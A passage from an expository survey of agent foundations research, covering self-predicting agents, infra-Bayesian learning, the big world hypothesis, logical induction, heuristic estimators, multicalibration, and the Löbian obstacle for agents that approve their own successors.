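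A prisoner's dilemma shows the difference. With their payoffs, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that its opponent is an exact copy of itself, and thinks a non-copy would cooperate half the time.

An agent that treats its own action as outside the model assigns the same probability to its opponent cooperating whichever move it considers. If that probability is 50%, cooperating is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. Defecting is ahead by exactly 1 at any other probability too, even if the agent is sure that its opponent is a copy of itself.

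The agent that predicts itself uses a different probability for each move. If it cooperates, a copy cooperates too, so the chance that the opponent cooperates is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%. If it defects, only an opponent who isn't a copy might cooperate, so the chance is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5%.

| | Chance that the opponent cooperates | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Outside agent cooperates | 50% | 1.0 |
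| Outside agent defects | 50% | 2.0 |
| Self-predicting agent cooperates | 95% | 1.9 |
| Self-predicting agent defects | 5% | 1.1 |

The self-predicting agent cooperates, although it cares only about its own payoff. With these payoffs, it cooperates whenever it thinks the other player is more likely than not to be a copy of itself. Philosophers disagree about whether it is rational to treat one's own choice as evidence in this way.

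An agent that starts out doubting that the other is a copy can also come to cooperate, though this depends heavily on its initial beliefs. Meulemans and colleagues work through a repeated version of the game in which two identical agents care only about the current round. Suppose each begins with a 30% belief that the other is a copy, and that of all the strategies they consider possible, half defect in the first round and a quarter defect in both of the first two. Both agents defect at first. Copies are more likely than strangers to make matching moves, so the belief rises to 46% after one round and 63% after two, and both cooperate from the third round on. If instead half the strategies they consider would always defect, a run of matching defections is weaker evidence that the other is a copy, so the belief never passes 46% and they defect forever.

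Meulemans and colleagues argue that the starting belief in copies should be high, because a universe with two identical agents takes roughly half as long to describe as one with two different agents of similar complexity. This argument follows from the extra weight AIXI already gives to short programs, so it would be less persuasive to someone who doubts that description length is a good guide to what the world contains.

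All of this requires the agent's hypotheses to include the universe it is in, so the grain of truth problem returns in a harder form. Meulemans and colleagues solve it with reflective oracles and with a new construction called a reflective universal inductor. This predictor averages over all programs of a certain kind, and those programs can query the predictor's own forecasts. They prove that a consistent predictor of this sort exists. However, each program has to fix the number of queries it may make before it prints its next symbol, which rules out planning over an unlimited future. Reflective oracles allow such planning but distort the forecasts, because they arbitrarily assign the probability of programs that never finish.

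A self-predicting agent can in principle handle the button on the robot's casing, but only if it uses its predictions about itself. The version with perfect planning ignores these predictions and assumes, as AIXI does, that it will choose well at every later step. A more limited version can account for being altered, because it plans a fixed number of steps ahead and then relies on its forecast of what it will actually do. If that forecast includes bad choices after the button press, the agent values pressing the button at 1 point and leaving it alone at 10.

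### Sets of probability distributions

Reflective oracles and self-prediction keep the realizability assumption and enlarge the set of hypotheses until it holds. Vanessa Kosoy's approach, infra-Bayesianism, requires less of each hypothesis. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis gives a set of probability distributions over what might follow an action and leaves open which one applies, whereas an ordinary hypothesis gives exact probabilities. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot. Fixed probabilities describe the movement of objects fairly well, but the people in the house may react to the robot's past actions in ways that no manageable model captures. A hypothesis can give precise probabilities for the objects while leaving the people's reactions partly open. It is true as long as what happens stays within its limits, so the world can be much more complicated than any of the agent's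 hypotheses.

The agent judges an action by the worst distribution in its set. Suppose one lever pays out with a probability somewhere between 40% and 90%, and another pays out exactly half the time. The first lever counts as 0.4 and the second as 0.5, so the agent pulls the second. A learner doesn't know at the start which hypothesis is true. Its regret is how far its earnings fall short of the worst-case expected earnings of an agent that did know. Over 1,000 pulls that standard is 500 payouts, so a learner that collects 470 has a regret of 30. The standard is modest, since an agent that knew the first lever was really paying 90% would collect about 900. But several hypotheses can be true at once, and the learner must have low regret against each of them. If "the first lever pays 90%" is true and is also among its hypotheses, it has to collect nearly 900.

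*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) set out this framework for simple repeated choices and proved bounds on regret for certain kinds of hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy extended it to a much wider range of problems, including those in which each round is a sequence of actions. They showed that in an environment with S states and A actions, regret over T rounds of H steps each grows no faster than H√(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Counting only the dependence on T, the bound for a million rounds falls from 10,000 to 1,000. Under either bound, the average regret per round shrinks toward zero, so the agent learns.

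Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is not computationally efficient, so their proof does not supply a practical method. Kosoy and Pathak have since found an efficient algorithm for a special case, in which every hypothesis is a set of linear constraints on the average outcome, and the possible actions and outcomes each form a ball. Its regret still grows roughly with √T. They also proved that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so almost certainly no efficient algorithm exists for them.

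These results deal with a world too big to model, but the agent is still separate from that world. The agent sends actions and receives observations, and none of its hypotheses describes the machine it runs on. An environment may respond to everything the agent has done so far, which covers many of the ways other people and programs might react to it, but the environment can't change how the agent chooses.

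### The big world hypothesis

Machine learning researchers have arrived at part of the same problem through continual learning, the study of systems that never stop learning. In 2024, Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton named the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is so much bigger than the agent that the agent can't learn a final, best way to act and should keep adjusting to whatever part of the world it is in. *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (2025) further concludes that a long-lived agent should manage its own use of computing power, and studies agents that control how often they make decisions.

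Experimenters usually create a big world by limiting the agent, such as by capping its memory. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that such limits are arbitrary and lose the benefits of larger models. They instead limit the agent by embedding it in its environment, an idea for which they cite Demski and Garrabrant. Their environment is a computation that can run any program and in which each part depends only on its neighbours. One example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn black or white according to the eight cells around them. The agent is a pattern in a finite patch of that computation. The environment is always larger than the patch, so every agent is limited and more capacity still helps.

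They then define a goal for such an agent, called interactivity. It is the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's future behaviour, minus the length of the shortest program that does so when given its past behaviour. An agent that repeats one action scores low because its future is simple, and an agent that acts at random scores low because its past doesn't help predict its future. To score high, an agent has to behave in complex ways that it could learn to predict. Nobody can compute these lengths in general, so Lewandowski and colleagues instead compare the prediction errors of a predictor that keeps learning with those of one that has stopped. They prove that an agent pursuing this goal does worse if it stops learning.

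In their experiment, there is no outside world. The agent sees only its own actions and has to keep producing behaviour that is new but learnable. Deep networks with a standard nonlinear component, the ReLU, collapsed and produced actions with no predictable structure. Deep networks without it kept producing such behaviour, and did much better with more layers. This is surprising because practical systems depend on nonlinear networks, but an agent that observes only itself is far from any practical task.

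*The World Is Bigger!* was a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2025. Together with Self-AIXI, it shows that work on agents that model themselves can reach a core machine learning venue. The paper addresses Emmy's small size and her need to predict her own behaviour. It does not cover copies of the agent or other agents trying to predict it, which are the main concern of work on reflective oracles.

Lewandowski and colleagues also leave out damage to the agent. They prove that their embedded agent is equivalent to an ordinary one exchanging actions and observations with an environment, provided that the surroundings can affect its internal state only through its inputs. Under this condition, the agent's rule for updating itself never changes. The condition excludes, for example, a stray pattern in the Game of Life drifting into the agent's patch and breaking the machinery that carries out the rule.

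## Logical uncertainty: probabilities for claims not yet worked out

An agent too small to model its world is also too small to work out everything that follows from what it knows. For example, anyone who knows what π is has enough information to find its 87,653rd decimal digit, but almost nobody has calculated it. Until they do, one in ten seems a sensible probability that the digit is a 7. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses this example to show that standard probability theory forbids assigning that probability.

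Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including "1 + 1 = 2". An agent must therefore be as sure that the digit is a 7 as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning makes the agent sure that it isn't, so the probability of a 7 must be 0. The laws therefore allow only 0 or 1 for any claim that mathematics settles, and an agent can reliably pick the right one only by working out the answer. No agent can do that for every claim. Some calculations would outlast any computer, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop.

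The usual argument for these laws, which Bruno de Finetti made in 1937, is that someone whose probabilities break them will accept a "Dutch book", a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. But to be safe from such losses, a person would have to know every mathematical fact that any opponent knows. Suppose someone offers to buy or sell, for 10 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is a 7. Anyone who has computed the digit can profit without risk by buying the ticket if the digit is a 7 and selling it if not. Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that an implication should constrain an agent's probabilities only once the agent has proved it. That removes the contradiction but gives no guidance before the proof, when a probability would be most useful.

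### Prices that no efficient trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues keep the betting but limit the opponents' computing time. They treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. The market sets new prices every day while a "deductive process", such as a theorem prover, adds to a public list of proved sentences.

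A trader is a program that produces, each day, a rule for how many shares to buy or sell at any given prices. Its running time on day n may grow only as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, the usual definition of an efficient program. The rule must also be continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes the trader jump from buying to selling.

Because some sentences will never be proved or disproved, Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares under every assignment of "true" and "false" that agrees with the sentences proved so far and with the basic logic of "and", "or" and "not". A trader exploits the market if its net worth has no upper limit but never falls below some fixed amount under any of these assignments. The logical induction criterion is that no efficient trader exploits the market, and a logical inductor is any computable sequence of prices that meets it.

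Suppose a share in a sentence costs 70 cents and a share in its negation costs 50 cents. A trader can sell one of each for $1.20. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so the trader owes $1 and keeps 20 cents. This works whatever the sentence means, and even if nobody ever proves or refutes it. If the prices stayed the same, the trader could repeat the sale every day and make unlimited money at no risk.

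The rule becomes continuous if the trader sells s − 1 shares of each, where s is the sum of the two prices in dollars, and buys 1 − s shares of each when s is below 1. At 70 and 50 cents, it sells 0.2 shares of each and makes 4 cents. In general, it makes (s − 1)² dollars. A logical inductor must keep the total of these squares finite, which forces s toward 1. But s could still be 1.2 for the first million days, since the trader would make only $40,000 from that. Most of the guarantees about logical inductors have this form. Their proofs show that a trader could profit from some flaw in the prices, so the flaw must eventually fade, but they don't show when.

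The trader in this example does not predict whether the sentence is true. Logical induction differs in this way from most methods of combining expert advice, in which each expert makes its own predictions. A trader only needs to detect one kind of inconsistency in the combined prices, and many such traders together can enforce a complicated set of logical relationships.

### How the algorithm sets each day's prices

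The algorithm has to set prices that none of infinitely many traders can exploit. It lists all the efficient traders and brings in one more each day. It runs several copies of each trader, with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down any trade that could take a copy past its limit. It then combines all the trades into a single trader, giving so little weight to later traders and larger limits that the combined trader can never lose more than $2. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because its trades always include a fixed fraction of those made by one of that trader's copies.

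The algorithm then only has to beat the combined trader, and it has that trader's rule before it sets the day's prices. Each price could be adjusted by raising it by the number of shares the combined trader would buy, or lowering it by the number it would sell, while keeping it between 0 and 1. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the trader either doesn't trade a sentence, buys it for $1, or sells it for $0, and none of these can make a profit.

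The theorem doesn't provide a way to find such prices, and repeating the adjustment can fail to reach them. In the example above, the trader sells 0.2 shares of each sentence at 70 and 50 cents, so the adjustment lowers the prices to 50 and 30 cents. These add up to only 80 cents, so the trader buys 0.2 shares of each, and the adjustment raises the prices back to 70 and 50 cents. The prices alternate between these two pairs forever, although any pair that adds up to $1, such as 60 and 40 cents, would work. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues therefore tries one set of prices after another. On day n it stops when the combined trader could gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars. Over all days these gains total at most $1, so the combined trader never exploits the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

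Continuity also handles self-referential sentences, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". A share is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents, because the sentence is then true, and nothing otherwise. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every other price, no price would balance the market. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling as the price rises must pass through a price at which it does neither.

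### What follows from the criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues list 17 properties that earlier writers wanted such a reasoner to have. They designed their algorithm to have two of them, being computable and hard to exploit in practice, and proved that ten more follow. This is good evidence that the criterion captures something important about reasoning, much as the Dutch book argument gained support by explaining so much of probability theory.

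The price of every sentence converges. If a price fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. In the limit, the prices obey the laws of probability, with theorems at $1 and refutable sentences at $0. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute have limiting prices strictly in between.

Convergence alone is easy to achieve, since a program could price every sentence at $0 and raise each to $1 when its proof appears. A logical inductor also learns patterns before the proofs arrive. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof that it does, and it takes vastly longer to run on each new input. Proving the claim for the nth input may require running the program, which could take far more than n days. But the claims are easy to write down, and from some point on the market prices the nth one near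 $1 by day n. If it kept pricing them too low, a trader would profit by buying them and waiting for the proofs. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who came to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved results after checking enough of the earlier ones. The prices of the three possible outputs for each input also come to total about $1, long before anyone knows which output is correct.

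When no efficient method can predict a sequence of claims, the market prices each claim at the frequency with which claims in the sequence are true. It prices "this digit of π is a 7" at about 10 cents, provided the digits are far enough out. The nth digit is not far enough out for day n, because a program can compute it in polynomial time, so the market must learn to price it correctly. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore use positions given by the Ackermann function, which grows too fast for any such program to compute the digits in time. Requiring the market to learn the nth digit is a severe standard for a limited reasoner, who might sensibly assign a probability of one in ten instead of computing it. The same construction works with more restricted traders, such as those that must run in linear time, but the prices then have weaker guarantees.

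Logical inductors are also calibrated: about 80% of the claims they price near 80 cents turn out true, if that proportion settles down at all. It may not settle if, for example, claims come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and the claims in each group are all true or all false, depending on whether a different distant digit of π is even. Fifty cents is the right price for each claim, but each group outnumbers all the earlier ones combined, so the latest group determines whether most claims so far are true. Garrabrant and colleagues prove a stronger result for any efficient selection of claims in which each outcome can be worked out before the market has to price the next claim. The average error on such a selection shrinks to zero.

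The market can price sentences about itself. For a series of sentences of the form "the price of this sentence on day n will be below 80 cents", the prices approach 80 cents so closely that no efficient trader can tell on which side they will fall. Logical inductors also have a form of self-trust, in that today's price comes to match the price the market expects to set later. Roughly, the probability of a claim, given that the market will later put it above 95%, is at least 95%. Self-referential sentences are an exception, which the theorem allows for. Systems that rely on formal proof can't have strong self-trust, and this is a serious obstacle to an agent approving its own successor.

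### No deadlines and no practical speed

All these guarantees concern the long run. If every price were set to zero on day 23, the sequence would still meet the criterion. No program can compute in general how long it takes a theorem's price to settle near $1. Suppose one could take any sentence and any margin, and give a day after which the price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. One could then test any sentence by searching for a proof while also checking, for smaller and smaller margins, whether its price was ever outside the margin after the given day. If the sentence were a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If not, its price would converge to something below $1, so the check would eventually find it outside a margin. This would decide which sentences are theorems, which no program can do.

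Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use", and compare them to Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor, which underlies AIXI's weighting of programs. Their algorithm also can't be directed at a question, so someone who wants to know about Goldbach's conjecture has to wait while it assigns probabilities to everything else. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) also points out that the theory puts no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can do and gives no usable estimate of how much computing a task needs. A theory that did both could make some machine learning experiments unnecessary by predicting their results, but logical induction is a long way from doing so.

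### From probabilities to choices

Logical induction gives an agent probabilities but no rule for choosing actions. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) consider a choice between a sure payment of 0.6 and a bet that pays the value, 0 or 1, of the 10^100th binary digit of π. The standard theory of rational choice can only recommend computing the digit, but the sensible choice for anyone who can't is to take the 0.6.

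One might expect to get this answer by taking a logical inductor's probabilities and choosing the option with the highest expected payoff. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that this fails because an agent would need reliable beliefs about what would happen if it took actions that it doesn't in fact take. They avoid the problem by judging an agent only by the rewards it receives. In each round, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. A "hypothesis" likewise recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent is rational in their sense if it meets two conditions:

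- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must have tested its advice often enough to show that it doesn't deliver. The total shortfall between promises and rewards has to grow without limit.

Suppose the agent faces this choice repeatedly, with ever more distant digits. The hypothesis "take the sure payment and expect 0.6" always predicts the reward correctly, so the agent can estimate less than 0.6 only finitely many times. By the first condition, its average reward must then be at least 0.6. The digits pay only 0.5 on average, so unless the agent can predict them, it has to take the sure payment almost every time.

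Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to its wealth. The winner chooses the option, pays its bid and keeps the reward. A hypothesis that bids 0.9 on a distant digit loses 0.4 on average and soon runs out of money. Every hypothesis also receives a small, shrinking allowance, which gives it further chances to bid. Under one schedule they suggest, the first hypothesis on the list receives about 14 units over the first million rounds, so the agent never stops testing bad hypotheses but tests them less and less often.

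This agent needs only slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests, and Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the same amount would not be enough. It avoids logical induction's search for balanced prices. But it optimizes only the current round's reward, its guarantees still concern the long run, and it has nothing like a logical inductor's consistency between related claims. Whether a modified criterion could supply that consistency is an open question.

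### Estimates based on arguments

The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, wants a method for estimating a quantity from a set of arguments. Its starting point is that mathematicians often treat quantities as independent until they have a reason not to. Near one million, for example, about one number in 14 is prime. If being prime were independent for n and n + 2, both would be prime about once in 196 numbers. But if n is prime, it is odd, so n + 2 is also odd. This doubles the chance that n + 2 is prime and raises the estimate to 1 in 98. A second argument, about multiples of 3, lowers it to about 1 in 131. Each step is reasonable, though none of them proves anything about how many such pairs exist.

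*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) lists six properties that a general "heuristic estimator" should have. For example, its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates, and irrelevant or repeated arguments should not change an estimate. For any proof that a quantity is not negative, there should also be a matching argument that keeps the estimate from being negative. The paper identifies no estimator with all six properties.

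*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) adds a requirement close to logical induction's self-trust. Suppose an estimator has been given only the argument about odd numbers and is asked to predict its estimate after the argument about multiples of 3. It should answer 1 in 98, its present estimate, because if it expected a lower estimate later, its present estimate should already be lower. The estimator should also be unable to predict its own errors from estimates based on fewer arguments. Logical induction has an algorithm that provably works but is far too slow to run. Heuristic estimators might be quick enough to use, since they don't have to consider every possible pattern, but researchers have set out requirements for them without yet finding a general method.

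### Efficient prediction of simple patterns

Another way to make progress is to set a more modest goal. *Stringological sequence prediction I* (Kosoy, 2026) gives algorithms that predict the next symbol in a sequence using little time and memory. It also gives a limit on the number of mistakes they make, which depends on the sequence's complexity, measured in two ways.

The first is the size of the smallest "straight-line program", a list of rules that each join two earlier pieces. The string "ab" repeated 1,024 times needs only 11 rules, one to join "a" and "b" and ten that each double the result. The second is the number of states in the smallest automaton, a very simple machine, that can read a position and output the symbol there. Suppose the symbol at each position is 1 if the position, written in binary, contains an odd number of 1s. A machine with two states can compute this by switching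 state each time it reads a 1.

Unlike logical induction, these algorithms have an error bound that applies at a definite time and a practical running time. But they handle a much narrower class of patterns, and they predict symbols in a single sequence, so they have no counterpart to the relation between a sentence and its negation. Kosoy continued the series with *Stringological sequence prediction II* (2026), on related measures of complexity, and *Stringological sequence prediction III* (2026), on a tradeoff between efficiency and the range of patterns covered.

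### Close relatives in learning theory

Researchers with no connection to agent foundations have developed similar ideas for forecasts about data, the oldest of which is calibrated forecasting. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when the forecast is 70%. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in *Biometrika* in 1998 that a forecaster can achieve this in the long run whatever the weather, even if an opponent who knows the method chooses the weather to prevent this. An opponent might make it rain exactly when the forecast is below 50%, which creates the same problem as the self-referential sentence about prices. Foster and Vohra's forecaster avoids the problem by choosing forecasts partly at random, whereas logical induction relies on continuous traders.

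Calibration alone is a weak test because, as *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes, a forecaster can pass it by always predicting the average. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are old and half are young, and that 70% of the old and 30% of the young fall ill. A forecast of 50% for everyone is perfectly calibrated but useless to any particular patient. Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced in 2018, requires calibration within every group in a large family, such as all groups that a simple program can pick out. The 50% forecast fails this test because it is 20 points too low for the old.

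The formal definition closely resembles the theorem about average errors in logical induction. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) measures the multicalibration error as the largest value, over all tests d and all ranges of forecasts, of

| average of (forecast − true probability) × d × [1 if the forecast is in the range, otherwise 0] |

For logical induction, the corresponding quantity is

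sum of w × (price − truth) ÷ sum of w

where truth is 1 or 0 and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that an efficient rule gives to each claim, possibly depending on the prices. Both formulas multiply the forecaster's error by the output of a limited test, and both require the result to be small for every test in the family.

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) makes the role of the tests, which correspond to the traders in logical induction, more explicit. Suppose we simulate each patient's outcome by tossing a coin weighted by the forecast. The forecasts are good if no test in the family can tell the real outcomes from the simulated ones much better than by guessing. A 2021 result, described in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, shows that multicalibration is equivalent to one version of this condition, in which the test's inputs are the outcome, the forecast and whether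 the patient belongs to a given group.

The main difference is that these methods learn only from outcomes. If a forecaster often gave a claim 70% and its negation 50%, a multicalibration test could eventually detect the error, because at least one set of forecasts would be wrong on average. A trader can detect it from a single pair of forecasts without seeing any outcome, even if nobody will ever settle the sentence. Multicalibration also has no deductive process whose results the forecasts could predict before it reaches them, and its usual form assumes that the cases come from a fixed distribution and that the forecasts don't affect them.

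Multicalibration, by contrast, gives guarantees for finite amounts of data. For example, one can calculate how many patients are needed to bring the error below 5% with 99% confidence. To allow for this, *Outcome Indistinguishability* defines multicalibration to exclude forecasts that occur too rarely within a group to check, as long as they cover no more than a small fraction of the group.

| Approach | Opponents or tests | Uses logical links between claims | Guarantee at a definite time | Where it appeared |
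|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical induction | All efficient traders | Yes | No | TARK, 2017 |
| Calibrated forecasting | Checks on each level of forecast | No | Yes | *Biometrika*, 1998 |
| Multicalibration | A chosen family of groups | No | Yes | ICML, 2018 |
| Outcome indistinguishability | A chosen family of tests | No | Yes | STOC, 2021 |

STOC is one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) appeared at TARK. Multicalibration was published at a core machine learning venue. Its definition, like the logical induction criterion, covers a whole family of computationally limited tests, so that kind of abstraction did not prevent publication. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues applied it to a problem machine learning researchers already had, that a predictor can be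 accurate overall but unfair to particular groups of people, and they gave an algorithm that learns from a finite sample.

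## Reflective stability: agents that reason about their own successors

An agent that can't work out everything that follows from its beliefs has to trust some of its successor's reasoning without checking it. Researchers first studied this problem in agents that act only when they can prove the action is safe.

James Payor describes a simple version in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). Someone will either offer a program chocolate, or show it the code of another program and ask whether it accepts that program as its successor. The designers want the program to take the chocolate. They also want it to accept a wide range of successors, as long as every later program in the chain takes the chocolate too. The chocolate stands for any behaviour the designers want to last.

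A program is "good" if it takes the chocolate and so does every program in any chain of successors that starts with it. A natural design is a program A that takes the chocolate and accepts a successor only after finding a proof, in a formal system T, that the successor is good. T is a set of axioms and rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Anyone who believes that T proves only true statements can see that A is good. But A rejects an exact copy of itself, because T can't prove that the copy is good.

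### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, says that if a formal system proves "if P is provable in this system, then P", it already proves P. The system can therefore prove such a conditional only for statements it can prove anyway, even though the conditional just means that the system's proofs of P are reliable.

The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

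1. Suppose T proves "if P is provable in T, then P".
2. Add "not P" to T as an extra axiom. The enlarged system proves that P is not provable in T, since otherwise P would be true.
3. If T can't prove P, then adding "not P" to T can't lead to a contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this argument too, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
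5. So "not P" contradicts T, which means that T proves P.

Suppose that T could prove A's copy good. T would have to prove that every program the copy accepts is good. The copy accepts a program exactly when T proves that program good, so T would have to prove, for every program Y, "if T proves that Y is good, then Y is good". This includes a program R that always refuses chocolate. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove that R is good. But T can also prove that R is not good, by working through R's code, and a system that proves both a statement and its negation proves everything. A would then accept any successor, including R.

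Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in their 2013 paper. Their term "tiling agents" refers to the repeating pattern that very similar successors form. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced the paper, credits Mihály Bárász and Paul Christiano with substantial refinements at MIRI's workshop in November 2012. The obstacle only affects successors that rely on proofs as A does. A can still accept a program that always takes the chocolate and never accepts a successor of its own, because it is easy to prove in T that such a program is good.

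### A tower of stronger systems

One partial escape is to give each program a stronger system than its successor. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. T₁ is T₀ plus the principle that everything T₀ proves is true. T₂ adds the same principle about T₁, and T₃ adds it about T₂. A program that starts with T₃ can then approve three rewrites:

1. The T₃ program considers a successor that uses T₂. This successor will accept only programs that T₂ proves good. T₃ includes the principle that T₂'s proofs are correct, so the T₃ program can prove its successor good.
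2. The T₂ program accepts a successor that uses T₁, by the same argument.
3. The T₁ program accepts a successor that uses T₀.

The T₀ program has no weaker system to give a successor, so it can't approve another one of this kind. Starting with T₁₀₀ would only postpone the problem. Each successor in the tower also has a weaker system than the program before it, whereas the purpose of rewriting oneself is usually to improve.

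In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) built one step of such a tower in the proof assistant HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). They used an "outer" copy of this logic to reason about an "inner" copy. Given a statement, their software produces a theorem in outer HOL of the form "if inner HOL proves this statement, then it is true". Earlier work had shown that whatever inner HOL proves holds in every structure that satisfies its axioms. The new software builds one such structure in which the inner statement means the same as the outer one. It has about 1,800 lines of code, supported by about 1,000 lines of proofs.

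Outer HOL needs an extra assumption to do this, because of Gödel's theorem. Fallenstein and Kumar assumed that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This is a size of infinity too large to reach from smaller ones by standard operations such as taking all the subsets of a set. Set theorists often study this assumption, but it can't be proved from the usual axioms of mathematics.

Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install a new version of itself. Before installing one, it could check that the update installer is unchanged and require a proof that the rest of the new version is safe. People would then have to verify the installer only once, but nobody could ever improve it. To let the installer change, the system has to trust proofs about versions that will themselves trust proofs, so it needs several levels of the tower. Outer HOL can trust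 proofs that assume n nested inaccessible cardinals only if it assumes n + 1 of them.

Fallenstein and Kumar avoid a fixed countdown by making the number of levels a variable, a technique called model polymorphism. Each new version needs a proof that, for every number t, if there are t levels, it and any successors it permits will behave safely for t updates. Three levels, for example, are enough to trust the second version's proof that two levels make it safe for two updates, so the first version is safe for three. The same argument works for any number, so every version can use the same rule as its predecessor. The designers still have to assume there are enough levels for all the updates. They can get every finite number by assuming a still larger infinity, called a Mahlo cardinal.

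Fallenstein and Kumar used the operating system only as an illustration. They automated the proofs it would need but did not build it. MIRI said in December 2015 that their next goal was to develop toy models of agents in HOL. It thought implementing the theory would show where the engineering difficulties were, and the work did reveal some that were not obvious from earlier theory. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one definition apply to many types of object.

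A proof checker called Milawa already allowed users to replace the whole checker if they proved that the old version could have proved everything the new one accepts. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here because Milawa never has to establish that whatever it proves is true. The new checker may find proofs faster, but it can't prove anything the old one couldn't.

### Proving that later proofs will exist

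Payor's own solution to the chocolate problem changes what the program has to prove. A program is defined as "good*" if it takes the chocolate and accepts only successors that T proves are good*. The definition refers to itself, but only through what T proves, and logicians have a standard way to construct such definitions.

The program now accepts a successor only when T proves it good*. To accept a copy of itself, it has to prove that the copy takes the chocolate and that T proves every successor the copy accepts to be good*. The second part is trivial, because the copy accepts only successors that T proves good*. The program can therefore prove that every later successor will have a safety proof, without having to prove in advance that all those proofs will be correct.

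However, someone outside still has to trust T. The program can't conclude that every later program will take the chocolate, only that each will come with a proof. Payor also calls the method brittle. For example, the program would reject a successor that looks for a proof that a safety proof exists, rather than for the safety proof itself, because accepting it would require trusting T's proofs, which the program still can't do. Payor says that others proposed the idea behind the method at least 13 years earlier.

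One reader objected that many definitions could satisfy the same self-referential condition, so programs using different ones might not trust each other. The reader then withdrew the objection, because Löb's theorem makes all these definitions provably equivalent.

### Trust without certainty

Löb's theorem fails if one replaces "T proves P" with "the agent gives P a high probability". Abram Demski pointed out in *Probabilistic Payor Lemma* (2023) that the Löbian obstacle therefore does not apply to probabilistic self-trust. A weather forecaster can be confident that her forecasts are accurate while giving rain tomorrow a probability of 1%, but a formal system that proves "if I can prove it will rain, it will rain" can also prove that it will rain.

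Probabilistic agents can avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, but this doesn't show that they will "tile", meaning approve successors similar to themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) says that Stuart Armstrong noticed this way around the theorem in 2013 but did not show that such agents tile. The paper sketches some basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility using several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before making its observations. The self-trust of logical inductors is guaranteed only in the long run, so it provides little assurance about a particular successor built next week.

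Small doubts can also add up. If each generation has a 1% chance of building a bad successor, the chance that none of the first 100 does so is about 37%. A reader of Payor's post suggested shrinking the allowed risk with each generation. If it starts at 1% and halves each time, the total risk stays below 2% no matter how many generations follow. But each generation would then have to keep the risk to half of what the last was allowed, and it would need good reason to trust the probabilities it used.

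Probabilistic reasoning also loses some uses of Löb's theorem, including a way for two programs that can read each other's code to cooperate. Payor's lemma, named after James Payor, is a possible replacement. Write □x for "x is provable". The two results are then:

- Löb's theorem: if a system proves □x → x, it proves x.
- Payor's lemma: if a system proves □(□x → x) → x, it proves x.

Andrew Critch explains the lemma in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (2023) by letting x mean that everyone in a group cooperates. Call the group trustworthy if it will cooperate whenever it can verify that it will cooperate. Suppose it is provable that the group will cooperate if it can verify that it is trustworthy. The proof then goes as follows:

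1. If the group cooperates, it is trustworthy, because it does what verified cooperation would require.
2. So if the group can verify that it will cooperate, it can verify that it is trustworthy.
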